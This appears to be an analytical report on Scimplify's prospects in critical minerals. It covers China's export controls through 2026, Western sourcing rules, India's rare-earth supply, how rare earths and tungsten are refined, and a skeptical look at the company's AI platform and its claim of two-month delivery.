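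Another American laser maker, Lumentum, paid AXT $43.5 million in advance to reserve wafers under a contract that runs to the end of 2031. AXT will make most of those wafers in Beijing and needs Chinese permits to export them. Lumentum evidently cares about getting enough material, yet it committed to this supplier for five years, so a shortage caused by Chinese controls does not automatically send buyers outside China.

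Scimplify has a better chance of selling some of the chemicals used on the wafers. Announcement No. 10 also covers trimethylindium and triethylindium, which manufacturers use to grow thin layers on wafers. Making these compounds is closer to the organic chemistry Scimplify knows than growing crystals is, though chipmakers demand extreme purity. Scimplify would still need indium, and China produces most of it.

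### China's controls from 2023 to December 2026

China has added controls material by material, and has suspended some of them during trade talks with the United States.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2023 | Licences for certain kinds of graphite |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
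| February 2025 | Licences for indium phosphide and some tungsten products |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, on processing equipment and on foreign products with Chinese rare earths in them |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the October 2025 controls and the ban on exports to the United States |
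| January 2026 | Tighter controls on exports to Japan |
| November 2026 | Two-month extensions of both suspensions |

The October 2025 controls were due to return on 10 November 2026. The day before, the ministry extended their suspension to 10 January 2027 in a statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry later suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January. The ban on sales to American military users remained in force throughout.

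In December 2026, exporters therefore still need licences for the materials that China listed between August 2023 and April 2025. These include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) warns against treating the extension as a settlement. That seems right, since two months is far too short to build a refinery.

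The suspended rules would restrict exports of Chinese processing equipment. The IEA says few companies outside China make the machinery for separating rare earths and turning them into metal. If the controls return in January, Scimplify may have to pay more and wait longer to equip its planned American facilities.

### The restrictions on Japan

Japan has had no such relief. After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japanese forces might act if China attacked Taiwan, China tightened export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Chavez (2026) notes in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* that China did not say which items the rules covered. China's foreign ministry said the measures are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent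 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

By June 2026, China had reported no exports of dysprosium or terbium to Japan that year, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Exports of some intermediate forms of tungsten had also stopped. Shipments of light rare earths, which need no licence, were not seriously disrupted. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that germanium and graphite shipments hardly changed, while magnet exports fell by 35% between April and May.

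Japanese records also show a decline, with imports of dysprosium raw materials from all countries falling 82% to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). The article reports no imports from China in January, February, May or June, which suggests that some arrived in March or April, although Chinese records show no exports in those months. The quantity involved was small, and the two customs services may classify the material differently, or a cargo may have travelled through a third country.

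The shortage has lasted into the winter. In November 2026, a panel of twelve, including former senior Japanese officials, warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths among companies and industries, as 유 (2026) reports in *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*.

This is the best evidence of demand for what Scimplify wants to sell, but Japanese buyers can also use scrap. Sumitomo Electric and Mitsubishi Materials, two of Japan's biggest tungsten processors, have offset some of the loss that way. Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70% of its feedstock from recycling and wants to reach 100% by 2030. If it succeeds, it will have little need for a new supplier of tungsten intermediates from India or elsewhere.

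### What European and American rules require

Under the European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act, by 2030 no single outside country should supply more than 65% of the Union's consumption of any strategic raw material, at any relevant stage of processing. This is a benchmark for the Union as a whole, although Stanciuc calls it a cap. A German magnet maker can still buy everything from China without paying a fine. The Act does require some large manufacturers to assess their supply-chain risks, and governments to speed up permits for projects that the European Commission selects.

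China supplies more than 90% of the EU's rare earths, according to Stanciuc. Meeting the benchmark would mean moving at least 25 percentage points of consumption to other countries, and India would count. But individual companies would need a reason to switch, such as subsidies, contracts or fear of another shortage. The G7's similar pledge, a 60% limit for rare earths by 2030, does not bind companies either.

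American defence purchasing rules are much stricter, though civilian manufacturers can still buy from China. The rules already stop defence contractors from supplying certain magnets and tungsten and tantalum products melted or produced in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. From 1 January 2027 the restriction will also cover mining, refining and separation in those countries. The rules apply to tungsten metal powder, tungsten heavy alloys and the two main types of rare-earth magnet, but not to indium phosphide. They also exempt some off-the-shelf products and small purchases, and the Pentagon can grant a waiver when it cannot find enough acceptable material.

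Defence buyers can afford to pay more for critical minerals. ABC News' *US companies are stepping up to cut reliance on China* (2026) quotes Anthony Balladon, a co-founder of the refiner Phoenix Tailings, as saying that a $150 million weapons system might contain only $20,000 to $30,000 of them. Even if their price rose tenfold, the system's cost would rise by less than 0.2%.

But the quantities are small. Balladon estimated that the American defence sector needs 50 to 100 tons a year of samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets. His company plans to reach a capacity of 120 tons in 2027 or 2028, with help from a $500 million Pentagon loan. It could then supply that whole market, leaving little room for a second newcomer. Balladon has an interest in describing the need as urgent, but he gains little from describing the market as small.

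### India's supply of rare earths

Scimplify's products come mostly from India, but buying from an Indian factory ends a customer's reliance on China only if the factory's raw materials also come from elsewhere. If the factory makes metal from Chinese neodymium oxide, a delayed Chinese export licence stops production at the factory first and at the customer a few weeks later. Scimplify has not published a breakdown of where its raw materials come from.

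Trade statistics can hide this dependence because customs records usually name the last country that substantially processed a material. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that the United States imports rare-earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia that were made from concentrates and intermediates from Australia, China and other countries. Oxide that an Indian plant made from Chinese intermediates could appear in American records as Indian.

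Under the new defence rule, a magnet will fail from January if it contains neodymium separated by a Chinese company, even if every later step takes place elsewhere. If reinstated, China's suspended controls would also require a Chinese licence for trade in foreign-made parts containing Chinese rare earths, so Scimplify would need China's permission to sell such a magnet from India to an American customer.

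India has rare earths of its own. Its beach sands contain monazite, a mineral rich in the lighter rare earths, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) has put the country's reserves at about 6.9 million tonnes of oxide, among the largest in the world. That figure deserves some caution because USGS's *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) attaches a footnote to it about a 2015 report from a single Indian mining operation.

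India has large reserves but produces just under 3,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide a year, less than 1% of the 390,000 tonnes that Mining Technology gives for world production in 2025. Monazite contains radioactive thorium, so the Indian government controls who may handle it, and a state company, IREL, does most of the mining and processing. A private company such as Scimplify cannot mine beach sand for monazite without the government's permission. Indian monazite also contains very little dysprosium or terbium, the two elements that Japan has found hardest to replace.

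In November 2025 India's cabinet approved a subsidy of Rs 7,280 crore, about $800 million, for factories able to make 6,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a year. The subsidy covers turning oxides into metal, alloys and finished magnets, but not separating the oxides. These magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so 6,000 tonnes would need about 1,800 tonnes of rare-earth metal, mostly neodymium and praseodymium. The two make up roughly a fifth of the rare earths in Indian monazite. India's current output contains about 600 tonnes of their oxides, which would yield about 500 tonnes of metal, less than a third of what the factories would need.

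The subsidy could therefore increase India's imports of oxide, at least at first. Scimplify might find customers among the new magnet makers, but it would also compete with them for IREL's small output. The IEA says India is likely to add some mining by 2035, but does not list it among the significant future refiners or magnet producers outside China. Unless Scimplify secures ore or oxide from a country such as Australia, or recycles old magnets, its rare-earth business in India will probably depend on China for some of its supply.

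### If China relaxes its controls

High prices outside China can disappear quickly. A plant that makes yttrium for $100 a kilogram would earn more than $1,000 on each kilogram at October's foreign price but lose $91 at the Chinese price. China could force the plant to close by issuing export licences promptly, without flooding the market.

China also cut rare-earth exports in 2010, and prices soared before falling for several years. Molycorp, which had spent heavily on reviving a Californian mine and its refinery, filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Japan, the main target in 2010, spent years trying to reduce its reliance on China but still lost most of its dysprosium imports in 2026. Many buyers evidently returned to cheaper Chinese supplies once they could. Others used less, and the IEA reports that Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30% from its 2010 level.

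This time some buyers seem willing to keep paying more. After China began granting licences in 2025 and magnet exports recovered, magnets from other countries still sold at a significant premium, according to the IEA. The added cost to consumers would also be low. Mining Digital's *IEA*, summarising the agency's latest outlook, puts critical minerals at about 3% of the price of an average electric vehicle. For a $40,000 car that is $1,200, so paying 20% more for the minerals would add $240.

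But the manufacturer has to pay that $240 before it can pass it on. If it makes a profit of $2,000 on each car and a competitor keeps buying from China, it gives up 12% of its profit to insure against a shortage that may never come. Managers often hold a few months' extra stock instead, which costs less. The case for a second source is much stronger in defence, where the law forces every contractor to pay the extra cost, and for materials such as yttrium, where a shortage of a few kilograms can stop an expensive production line.

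A new refinery needs customers who will commit before prices fall. According to the IEA, developers need to spend money before they have certain revenue, while customers want proof that a process works before they sign a long contract. If prices fall, Scimplify can stop ordering a material from a partner factory without closing a plant, but its planned American facilities will need steady orders.

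## How rare earths and critical metals are purified

*Recent Advances in Rare Earth Element Recovery* describes solvent extraction as the most common industrial way to obtain individual rare earths. Refiners dissolve the metals in acid, then stir the solution with an oily liquid that takes up some metals slightly more readily than others. Each step is simple and takes minutes, but it separates so little that a plant needs dozens or hundreds of steps in a row, which makes the plant expensive. Scimplify plans to spend part of its new funding on this kind of purification.

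### From ore to oxide

Miners crush the ore and concentrate the useful minerals, and refiners dissolve the concentrate in acid or a salt solution (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, *Selective Separation of Rare Earth Elements by Nanofiltration Membranes*, 2026). The resulting solution also contains other metals. In a University of Kentucky project on coal waste, the solution held about two kilograms of iron for every gram of neodymium (Honaker, *Multi-Sourced Collaboration for the Production and Refining of Rare Elements*, 2023). Tests at Virginia Tech showed that raising the pH to about 4.5 turned nearly all the iron and most of the aluminium into solids, leaving most of the valuable metals dissolved.

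Low-grade feed makes every later step more expensive. The Kentucky team estimated that a full-scale plant would cost $737 million to build and $220 million a year to run, and would bring in $91 million a year. Scrapped magnets are a far better feed, with roughly two grams of iron for each gram of rare earth.

Operators next stir the cleaned solution with kerosene that contains an extractant, an organic compound that binds metal ions. The usual extractants for rare earths are acids built around phosphorus, and they work by exchange:

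M³⁺ + 3HA ⇌ MA₃ + 3H⁺

Here M³⁺ is a dissolved rare-earth ion and HA is the extractant. Each metal ion that moves into the organic liquid releases three hydrogen ions into the water, making the water more acidic. The reaction is reversible. Most of the metal moves into the organic liquid in weak acid and returns to the water in strong acid, so operators can load and unload the extractant by changing the acidity.

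The stirring takes place in a mixer-settler, a stirred tank joined to a calm one. In the calm tank, the lighter organic liquid floats to the top, and the two liquids leave separately. Tall columns can do the same job in less space, but Honaker calls mixer-settlers the simplest and most common design.

The organic liquid now carries the wanted metal and some neighbouring metals. Operators remove the neighbouring metals by washing the liquid with a little acid or a solution of the pure product, a step called scrubbing. Lyon (2016), in *Separation of Adjacent Rare Earth Elements Using Solvent Extraction*, used a neodymium solution. The neodymium replaced praseodymium in the organic liquid, and the praseodymium went back into the water.

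Stronger acid then strips the metal out of the washed liquid and frees the extractant for reuse. Oxalic acid or ammonium bicarbonate turns the dissolved metal into an insoluble salt, and heating the salt in a furnace leaves the oxide. Magnet makers need metal, which producers make by passing a current through the oxide in a cell of molten fluoride salt. The Kentucky team estimated that nine of these cells, enough to make a tonne of metal a day, would cost about $2.3 million. That estimate covers only the cells, but it suggests that separation accounts for much more of a refinery's cost than this final step.

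### Why neighbouring rare earths are hard to separate

Nearly all dissolved rare earths have the same charge, +3. The electrons that distinguish one from the next lie deep inside the ion, where they have little effect on its chemistry, so the ions differ mainly in size. A praseodymium ion has a radius of 101.3 picometres (trillionths of a metre) and a neodymium ion 99.5, or 1.8% less, according to Feng and colleagues. The smaller ion usually binds the extractant a little more strongly because it has the same charge in less space. Lanthanum and lutetium, at opposite ends of the series, differ in radius by 20% and are much easier to separate. Cerium is also fairly easy to remove, because operators can oxidise it to a charge of +4.

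Chemists measure how readily an element moves into the organic liquid by its distribution ratio:

D = concentration in the organic liquid ÷ concentration in the water

The separation factor compares two elements, A and B:

β = D_A ÷ D_B

A β of 1 means that the extractant cannot separate them at all.

Kumari, Panda and colleagues, some of them at India's National Metallurgical Laboratory in Jamshedpur, measured these separation factors in a solution of monazite, India's main rare-earth mineral. With PC88A, a standard industrial extractant, at a pH of 2, the factor was 98 for praseodymium over lanthanum and 72 for neodymium over lanthanum. The ratio of the two gives a factor of only 1.36 for praseodymium over neodymium. This difference is so small that a change in conditions or a measurement error could reverse the order, and in working plants neodymium is normally the more extractable of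 the two. At a higher pH, the team moved more than 99% of the lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium into the organic liquid in five minutes, but the final product was a solution of mixed rare earths.

Suppose D is 1.2 for neodymium and 0.8 for praseodymium, which makes β 1.5. With equal volumes of the two liquids, the share of an element that moves into the organic liquid is D ÷ (D + 1), so 55% of the neodymium and 44% of the praseodymium move. If the water started with equal amounts of both, one stage raises neodymium's share of the metal from 50% in the original water to 55% in the organic liquid.

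### How many stages a separation needs

Refiners join many stages in a row, with the organic liquid flowing one way and the water the other. In the ideal case, each stage multiplies the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by β. To split an equal mixture into two products, each 99.9% pure, the ratio has to go from 1:999 at one end of the row to 999:1 at the other, which is a change of 999 × 999, or about a million times. The minimum number of stages is therefore

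N = ln(999 × 999) ÷ ln β.

This gives about 34 stages for a β of 1.5 and about 15 for a β of 2.5, so a better extractant can more than halve the length of the row. The same calculation works for other purities.

| Purity of both products | Impurities allowed, parts per million | Minimum stages, β = 1.5 | Minimum stages, β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 23 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 34 | 15 |
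| 99.99% | 100 | 45 | 20 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 57 | 25 |

Chemical engineers call the formula the Fenske equation and use it mainly for distillation. *Process Intensification of Chemical Exchange Method for Boron Isotope Separation* applies it in reverse, using the compositions at the two ends of a 10-centimetre device to calculate that the device achieved the same separation as 6.28 ideal stages.

The equation assumes total reflux, in which operators send everything that reaches either end of the row back into it and take out no product. Once they draw off product, less metal flows back along the row and each stage changes the ratio by less than β. Real stages also fall short because the liquids separate before the metals have finished moving between them, and droplets of one liquid leave with the other. Designers of distillation columns often start from about twice the minimum number of stages,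 which would turn 34 stages into nearly 70. Sending back more metal shortens the row, but the plant then needs bigger tanks and more acid and alkali for the same output.

A row of stages divides a mixture into only two parts, so a refinery with five separate products needs four rows. The refinery can use fewer stages if only one product has to be pure. Lyon started with three parts neodymium to one part praseodymium and reached over 99% neodymium with 12 washing stages. At a β of 1.5, the ideal minimum for that increase in purity would be about nine stages (ln 33 ÷ ln 1.5). In his design, the rest of the neodymium leaves with the praseodymium as didymium, a mixture that glassmakers buy for safety glasses and camera filters.

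Many magnet makers buy neodymium and praseodymium together, because the two do almost the same job in a magnet. Lyon gives the usual purity of neodymium for magnets as 99% to 99.9%, but says some finished magnets contain neodymium of only 96% purity. Scimplify could therefore sell the two metals as a mixture and skip one of the hardest separations, though it would still have to remove the lanthanum, cerium and samarium.

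### What a purity grade means

A material that is 99.9% pure can contain up to 1,000 parts per million of impurities. At 99.999%, which traders call 5N for its five nines, the limit is 10 parts per million. Buyers also need to know which impurities the seller counted. Rare-earth producers often state purity as a share of the rare earths alone and list iron, calcium and moisture separately, so "99.9% neodymium oxide" may contain well over 0.1% of other substances.

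Each extra nine of purity adds about 11 ideal stages at a β of 1.5. It also requires purer acid, cleaner tanks and more sensitive instruments, since a little rust from a pipe can spoil a 5N batch. Most rare-earth projects aim for lower purity. The University of Utah's *Purity at a premium in critical metals* lists one American project's targets as 90% to 99.99% for rare-earth oxides and salts, and 99.5% to 99.8% for metals.

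Chips need far higher purity because manufacturers control their conductivity by adding tiny amounts of other elements. A lightly treated silicon wafer might contain one boron atom for every 50 million silicon atoms. Silicon that is 99.999% pure could contain 500 foreign atoms for each of those boron atoms, enough to overwhelm the boron's effect. For the same reason, makers of indium phosphide commonly start with indium that is at least 99.9999% pure.

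Battery chemicals seldom need to be this pure overall, but limits on particular impurities can be strict. Dissolved iron or copper can deposit as metal on a cell's negative electrode and eventually cause a short circuit. Water reacts with the usual lithium salt to form hydrofluoric acid, which damages the electrodes.

### How tungsten refining differs

Tungsten is easier to separate from other metals than neodymium is. In alkaline water it forms tungstate, a negatively charged ion of tungsten and oxygen that stays dissolved, while most other metals in the ore form solids. Refiners heat the concentrate with soda ash or caustic soda, often under pressure, which dissolves the tungsten and leaves most of the calcium, iron and manganese behind. They then add small amounts of magnesium or aluminium salts to remove silica, phosphorus and arsenic.

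Molybdenum, tungsten's closest chemical relative, is the most troublesome impurity. Refiners usually add sulphide, which combines with molybdenum much more readily than with tungsten, and then acidify the solution so that the molybdenum drops out as a solid.

Many plants next use solvent extraction, but with amines, nitrogen compounds that take up negative ions. Because few similar ions remain, a handful of stages is enough. Ammonia strips the tungsten back into water, and evaporating the solution leaves crystals of ammonium paratungstate, the form refiners usually sell. Metal producers heat the crystals to form an oxide, then reduce it with hydrogen.

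A tungsten refinery needs pressure vessels and crystallisers, plus hydrogen furnaces if it makes metal, but it does not need the long rows of tanks that rare earths require. Tungsten looks like the easier of the two kinds of metal for Scimplify to start with, provided the company can find ore or scrap.

### Chromatography

Chromatography can separate rare earths without kerosene or rows of tanks. Operators load the mixed metals onto resin beads in a tall column, then pump in a solution of a ligand, a molecule that wraps around metal ions. Elements that the ligand binds more strongly spend more time in the moving liquid and leave the column sooner. According to Feng and colleagues, the ligand DTPA binds heavy rare earths 10 to 100 times more strongly than light ones. The elements leave in successive bands, and operators collect the pure middle of each band and run the overlapping edges through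 again.

According to Feng and colleagues, ion exchange and related resin methods achieve purities above 99.99%, but treating a ton of solution often takes several days. A ton of solution containing 10 grams of rare earths per litre would yield about 10 kilograms. That might be enough for a maker of laser crystals, but a magnet factory needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes a year.

ReElement Technologies, an Indiana company, is trying to scale up a process from Purdue University. TechSpot reports that it runs one site in Noblesville and is building a larger one in Marion, and that the company says its oxides are already pure enough for magnets. Its partner Vulcan Elements plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, which would take about 3,000 tonnes of rare-earth metal. According to TechSpot, scaling from pilot columns to thousands of tonnes is an unsolved engineering problem, because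 the resin has to last and the columns have to keep separating well at much higher flows.

In July 2026 the US government awarded ReElement $25 million for more equipment and working capital at its Marion site, according to Semiconductor Today's *ReElement awarded $25m from Industrial Base Fund*. The award, for expanding a single site, is as large as Scimplify's entire funding round.

Chromatography could still be useful to Scimplify for small orders of very pure material. Drug makers already use it, so some of the company's partner factories may have suitable columns and people who know how to run them.

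### What software can and cannot speed up

Software can help choose the extractant, acidity, flow rates and number of stages before anyone builds a plant. For *Design of Multi-Stage Solvent Extraction Process for Separation of Rare Earth Elements* (2023), researchers at the University of Kentucky measured how a mixture of rare earths divided between the two liquids under different conditions and fitted equations to the results. An algorithm then searched for the best arrangement of stages. For yttrium, the best arrangement it found had 8 stages for loading, 12 for washing and 3 for stripping, with a predicted purity of 99.52%.

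The model saves considerable time, because testing each arrangement with real liquids could take days or weeks. But the best predicted purity for lanthanum was only 85.41%, and the model showed that neodymium, praseodymium and cerium would be difficult to separate. Optimizing the number of stages cannot make up for an extractant that extracts two elements almost equally well.

The calculation also depends on laboratory measurements, because D changes with acidity and metal concentration, which vary along the row. In *Separation of Rare-Earth Elements from Nitrate Solutions by Solvent Extraction*, a team calculated a row of stages and then built it in the laboratory to improve the process. Other researchers use AI to choose which measurements to make, which can reduce the number of measurements but not the time each one takes.

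Liquids take time to move through a working plant. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Delay Identification of Rare Earth Extraction Process Based on Improved Time-Correlation Analysis*, estimated a delay of three to six minutes at each stage of a 30-stage row that separates praseodymium from neodymium, or 130 minutes for the whole row. Some of the metal also travels back and forth between stages, which is partly why a change in flow takes several hours or more to show in the products. An operator who adjusts the acid may have to wait that long to see whether it worked.

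Starting an empty plant takes even longer. If 100 stages each hold 1,000 litres of organic liquid with 20 grams of rare earths per litre, the row contains two tonnes of rare earths before it yields any pure product. The mixture at each end can take days or weeks to reach a steady composition. If that takes two weeks, and the customer wants three consecutive batches that take a week each, the last batch is ready after five weeks. The customer then has to run its own qualification tests.

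Purification also produces waste that takes time and equipment to treat. Plants usually neutralise the extractant with alkali before use, so that the water does not become too acidic as the metal moves across. Based on the exchange reaction, a tonne of neodymium oxide needs about 0.7 tonnes of caustic soda and leaves about a tonne of dissolved salt if the metal crosses into the organic liquid only once. With reflux it crosses repeatedly, so the real amounts are several times larger. If the ore is monazite, the waste also contains radioactive thorium. The owner must have the permits and treatment equipment before production starts.

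Building the plant usually takes the longest. A laboratory that already has a small row of mixer-settlers, such as the 32-stage system Lyon used at Idaho National Laboratory, can make samples quickly. Producing tonnes requires ordering, installing and testing full-sized tanks, pumps and controls, which commonly takes a year or more.

### What existing Indian plants could do

Plants that make drug or pesticide ingredients already have the equipment for some purification steps but would need to buy it for others.

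| Task | What a typical drug or pesticide plant has | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Making extractants and ligands | Reactors and distillation equipment | Tests for how well they separate metals |
| Purifying organic battery chemicals | Distillation, crystallisation and filters | Drier packing rooms and trace-metal tests |
| Dissolving oxides or scrap | Glass-lined, acid-resistant reactors | Dust control and safe venting of hydrogen |
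| Precipitating and filtering metal salts | Stirred tanks, filters and dryers | Separate equipment to avoid contamination |
| Separating neighbouring rare earths | A few tanks at most | Dozens of mixer-settlers, pumps and controls |
| Heating salts to oxides | Rarely a suitable furnace | A furnace that runs at up to about 1,000°C |
| Making metal | Nothing suitable | Molten-salt cells or hydrogen furnaces |

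These plants could take on precipitation more easily than any other metal-processing step, and it may be enough for some battery metals. CAS's *New technologies can increase critical metals supplies* describes how researchers separated cobalt from nickel by adding carbonate, which made the cobalt settle out while the nickel stayed dissolved. A plant can do this with a stirred tank and a filter. Precipitation alone usually purifies rare earths to less than 95%, according to Feng and colleagues, because neighbouring elements settle out together.

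Making the extractants may be the best fit for Scimplify. They are organic phosphorus compounds, and Indian pesticide makers have long experience with phosphorus chemistry. Scimplify could sell the extractants to new refineries outside China without building its own refinery. The market would be smaller than the one for purified metals, since refiners reuse an extractant many times before replacing it.

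Partner factories could also dissolve scrapped magnets, remove the iron and precipitate the rare earths as a mixed salt. They would then have to send the salt to a refinery that can separate the elements, and most such refineries are in China.

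## Scimplify's AI platform and its claim of two-month delivery

Scimplify presents SciNode as one platform for research, scale-up and manufacturing. In *Scinode*, a post on the product-launch site Product Hunt, Scimplify's marketing team writes that most companies use separate vendors for these jobs and that "something breaks at every handoff". SciNode connects a customer's technical requirements to "validated process pathways" and qualified factories. An AI layer called SCIRA interprets the requirements, maps out the steps and keeps the work moving "without manual coordination".

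Scimplify's profile on PharmaCompass, a directory for the drug industry, describes a platform called ATOMS that handles procurement, order tracking and regulatory compliance. SciNode overlaps with ATOMS enough that it may be an expanded and renamed version of it. If so, part of SciNode is probably ordinary order-management software.

Capterra's *Scinode Software Review 2026* (2026), a software directory listing, has more detail but is a weak source. Some of its text is probably boilerplate, because it includes freelancers among the typical users of a platform for making chemicals by the ton. It also has no user reviews, but this means little because Scimplify's own staff may be the main users.

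### What SciNode could do in an order

Neither the post nor the listing explains how SciNode's functions work, so an outsider has to infer their likely inputs and outputs from the tasks.

The company's wording doesn't make clear how much of the chemistry in process development its software does. A "validated" pathway is one that somebody has already tested, so SciNode may mostly look up known processes. A more ambitious system would use the target compound's structure, the specification, published reactions and Scimplify's own laboratory results to propose routes, conditions and the next experiments to run. AI can already do this kind of work. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* describes how the two companies used it to invent and confirm a new chemical process in 31 days. With either system, a chemist must still run the reaction with the raw materials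 the plant will buy, identify the impurities and measure the heat. According to a Scimplify job advertisement, in-house scientists do the company's route scouting.

Matching a job to a factory requires data on what the process needs and what equipment and permits each plant has. If every plant's details were already in a database, an ordinary search could reduce 500 factories to a shortlist. A language model would help most earlier, by extracting the data from audit reports and customers' emails. Scimplify's staff would still have to visit the plant, agree a price and confirm that the reactor is free, since availability can change within days.

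The quality of the audits matters more here than that of the model. Capterra mentions "capability mapping and pre-audit assessments", and a pre-audit assessment could be anything from a site inspection to a questionnaire the factory filled in itself.

Capterra's listing gives less detail on how the software plans technology transfer, stating only that "embedded scientists" oversee it and the batches. A model could compare the laboratory recipe with the plant's equipment records, draft the batch instructions and flag conflicts, such as a recipe that needs −20°C in a plant whose chiller can only cool to −10°C. Engineers would have to correct the draft, train the operators and run the pilot batch.

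Scimplify's competitors already use software for part of this. Sai Life Sciences, an Indian contract manufacturer, uses the simulation programs Dynochem, AspenOne and MixIT to predict how a process will perform at different scales. To give Scimplify an advantage, SciNode would have to do better than those programs, not just speed up paperwork. *Tech transfer in CDMOs*, from Syngene, another Indian contract manufacturer, warns that a rushed transfer of test methods leaves problems for the plant to discover during production. One is a hidden peak, where an impurity's signal lies beneath another substance's, so a bad batch can appear to pass.

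SciNode's clearest use of AI is checking records. According to Capterra, AI systems monitor batch records and compliance documents to catch problems early. The inputs are presumably approved instructions, operators' entries, instrument readings and certificates. A model could warn a quality manager that an operator had held a reactor at 65°C when the limit was 60°C, or that a certificate had expired. The manager would have to decide whether the batch was still usable, and the model could not detect a false entry that looked plausible.

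The value of such a check depends on its error rates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 batch records contain a serious fault, and the model catches 90% of the faulty records but also flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 67 records, 18 of them faulty and 49 good. A manager who checked only those 67 would have far less to read, but the two bad batches the model missed could reach customers.

Scimplify's post and Capterra's listing give no error rates for this or any other function. They also leave out which models SciNode uses, whether Scimplify trained them itself, what data they were trained on and how many orders have gone through the platform. Customers would object if Scimplify published their recipes, but other companies disclose more without doing that. SOLVE Chemistry trains its models on reaction data from its own equipment, which collects data 20 times faster than earlier high-throughput methods,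 according to Imperial College London's *London-based SOLVE Chemistry secures £4m to modernise chemical production*. Citrine, which sells AI for developing materials, says customers work on 380 projects a month and receive 70,000 suggested experiments, as reported in CHEManager's *Citrine Launches Catalyst and Apex to Make AI Easier for Materials Scientists* (2026). Citrine's numbers show that customers use the software, though they don't measure its accuracy.

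### The two-month claim

According to Stanciuc, Santhosh says that Scimplify has gone from a customer's requirement to delivered material in two months, compared with the usual 12 to 18. That would be true even if it had happened only once. With more than 1,000 customers, the company has presumably handled at least 1,000 orders. If 1% of them took two months and the rest took a year, Santhosh would still have at least ten examples to choose from.

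The claim doesn't specify a material or quantity. It could cover a few kilograms of a known additive or a tonne of dysprosium oxide, which nobody could supply in two months without a separation plant already running. It is also unclear from Santhosh's statement whether a working process existed when the customer called, and whether the two months began with the first enquiry or an agreed specification.

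Scimplify's two months probably do not include customer qualification, at least for demanding uses, because a battery maker's own tests can take longer than that. The usual 12 to 18 months may include it. ZONTAL's *Tech Transfer* gives the same range as the average time from starting to transfer an analytical method to "qualified production". That figure is not for whole chemical orders, and ZONTAL sells software for this work, so it benefits if the old way looks slow. Still, the match suggests that Santhosh may be comparing his first delivery with other companies' approved production. If qualification took another six months, Scimplify's total would be eight months, a saving of 33% to 56%, which would still be good but much less than the claim implies.

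### How much time AI would have to remove

Cutting 12 months to two removes 83% of the time, and cutting 18 months to two removes 89%. Suppose the steps follow one another, AI affects a fraction f of the original time, and it makes that part s times faster. The fraction of the original time that remains is

(1 − f) + f/s.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI made its part of the work instant, f/s would fall to zero and 1 − f would remain, so AI would have to affect at least 83% or 89% of the schedule to reach two months. The share would have to be larger if AI only sped up its part.

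| Speed of the work that AI affects | Share AI must affect, 12 months to 2 | Share AI must affect, 18 months to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 83% | 89% |
| 20 times faster | 88% | 94% |
| 10 times faster | 93% | 99% |
| 5 times faster | Impossible | Impossible |

Much of the time needed to fill a chemical order goes to waiting for raw materials, running reactors, drying, testing and shipping. Software can schedule these steps better but cannot make a dryer work ten times faster. AI could explain the whole gain only if paperwork took up an implausibly large share of the usual year. Rockwell Automation's *tech transfer solutions* recommends using AI to turn transfer documents into reusable data, but describes the biggest benefit as "pure labor efficiency". Saving an engineer 30 hours of typing shortens an order only if the plant was waiting for that engineer.

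AI could also save time by preventing mistakes. A failed pilot batch might delay an order by two months while the plant buys more raw material and finds another free week. If engineers could use a model to predict the failure, they would avoid that delay even though the reactor ran no faster. The fraction f should therefore include repeated work that AI prevents, so a large f is more plausible for troublesome new processes. But an order that normally goes wrong several times is unlikely to be delivered in two months.

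### A fast order without AI

Ordinary advantages could save the same amount of time. The schedule below compares two hypothetical orders. The first is for a new compound, and Scimplify does each step in turn. The second is for a compound Scimplify already knows how to make, and an audited factory has an idle reactor.

| Step | New compound, weeks | Known compound, weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the specification | 3 | 1 |
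| Develop or check the process | 18 | 1 |
| Find and audit a factory | 8 | 0 |
| Transfer the process and review safety | 5 | 2 |
| Wait for a free reactor | 8 | 0 |
| Wait for raw materials | 5 | 1 |
| Make and test the batch | 4 | 3 |
| Ship it | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 52 | 9 |

The second order takes about two months, 83% less time than the first, without using AI. Of the 43 weeks saved, 17 come from having a process ready and 16 from having an audited factory with an idle reactor. Ordering raw materials while the engineers transfer the process saves another four. The remaining six are saved because the specification and tests already exist and the operators have made something similar.

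If AI made the first three steps of the new order instant, including all the laboratory work, it would save 29 weeks. The other 23 weeks would remain, so the customer would still wait more than five months. Even with a model that good, Scimplify would need spare factory capacity and parallel work to deliver in two months.

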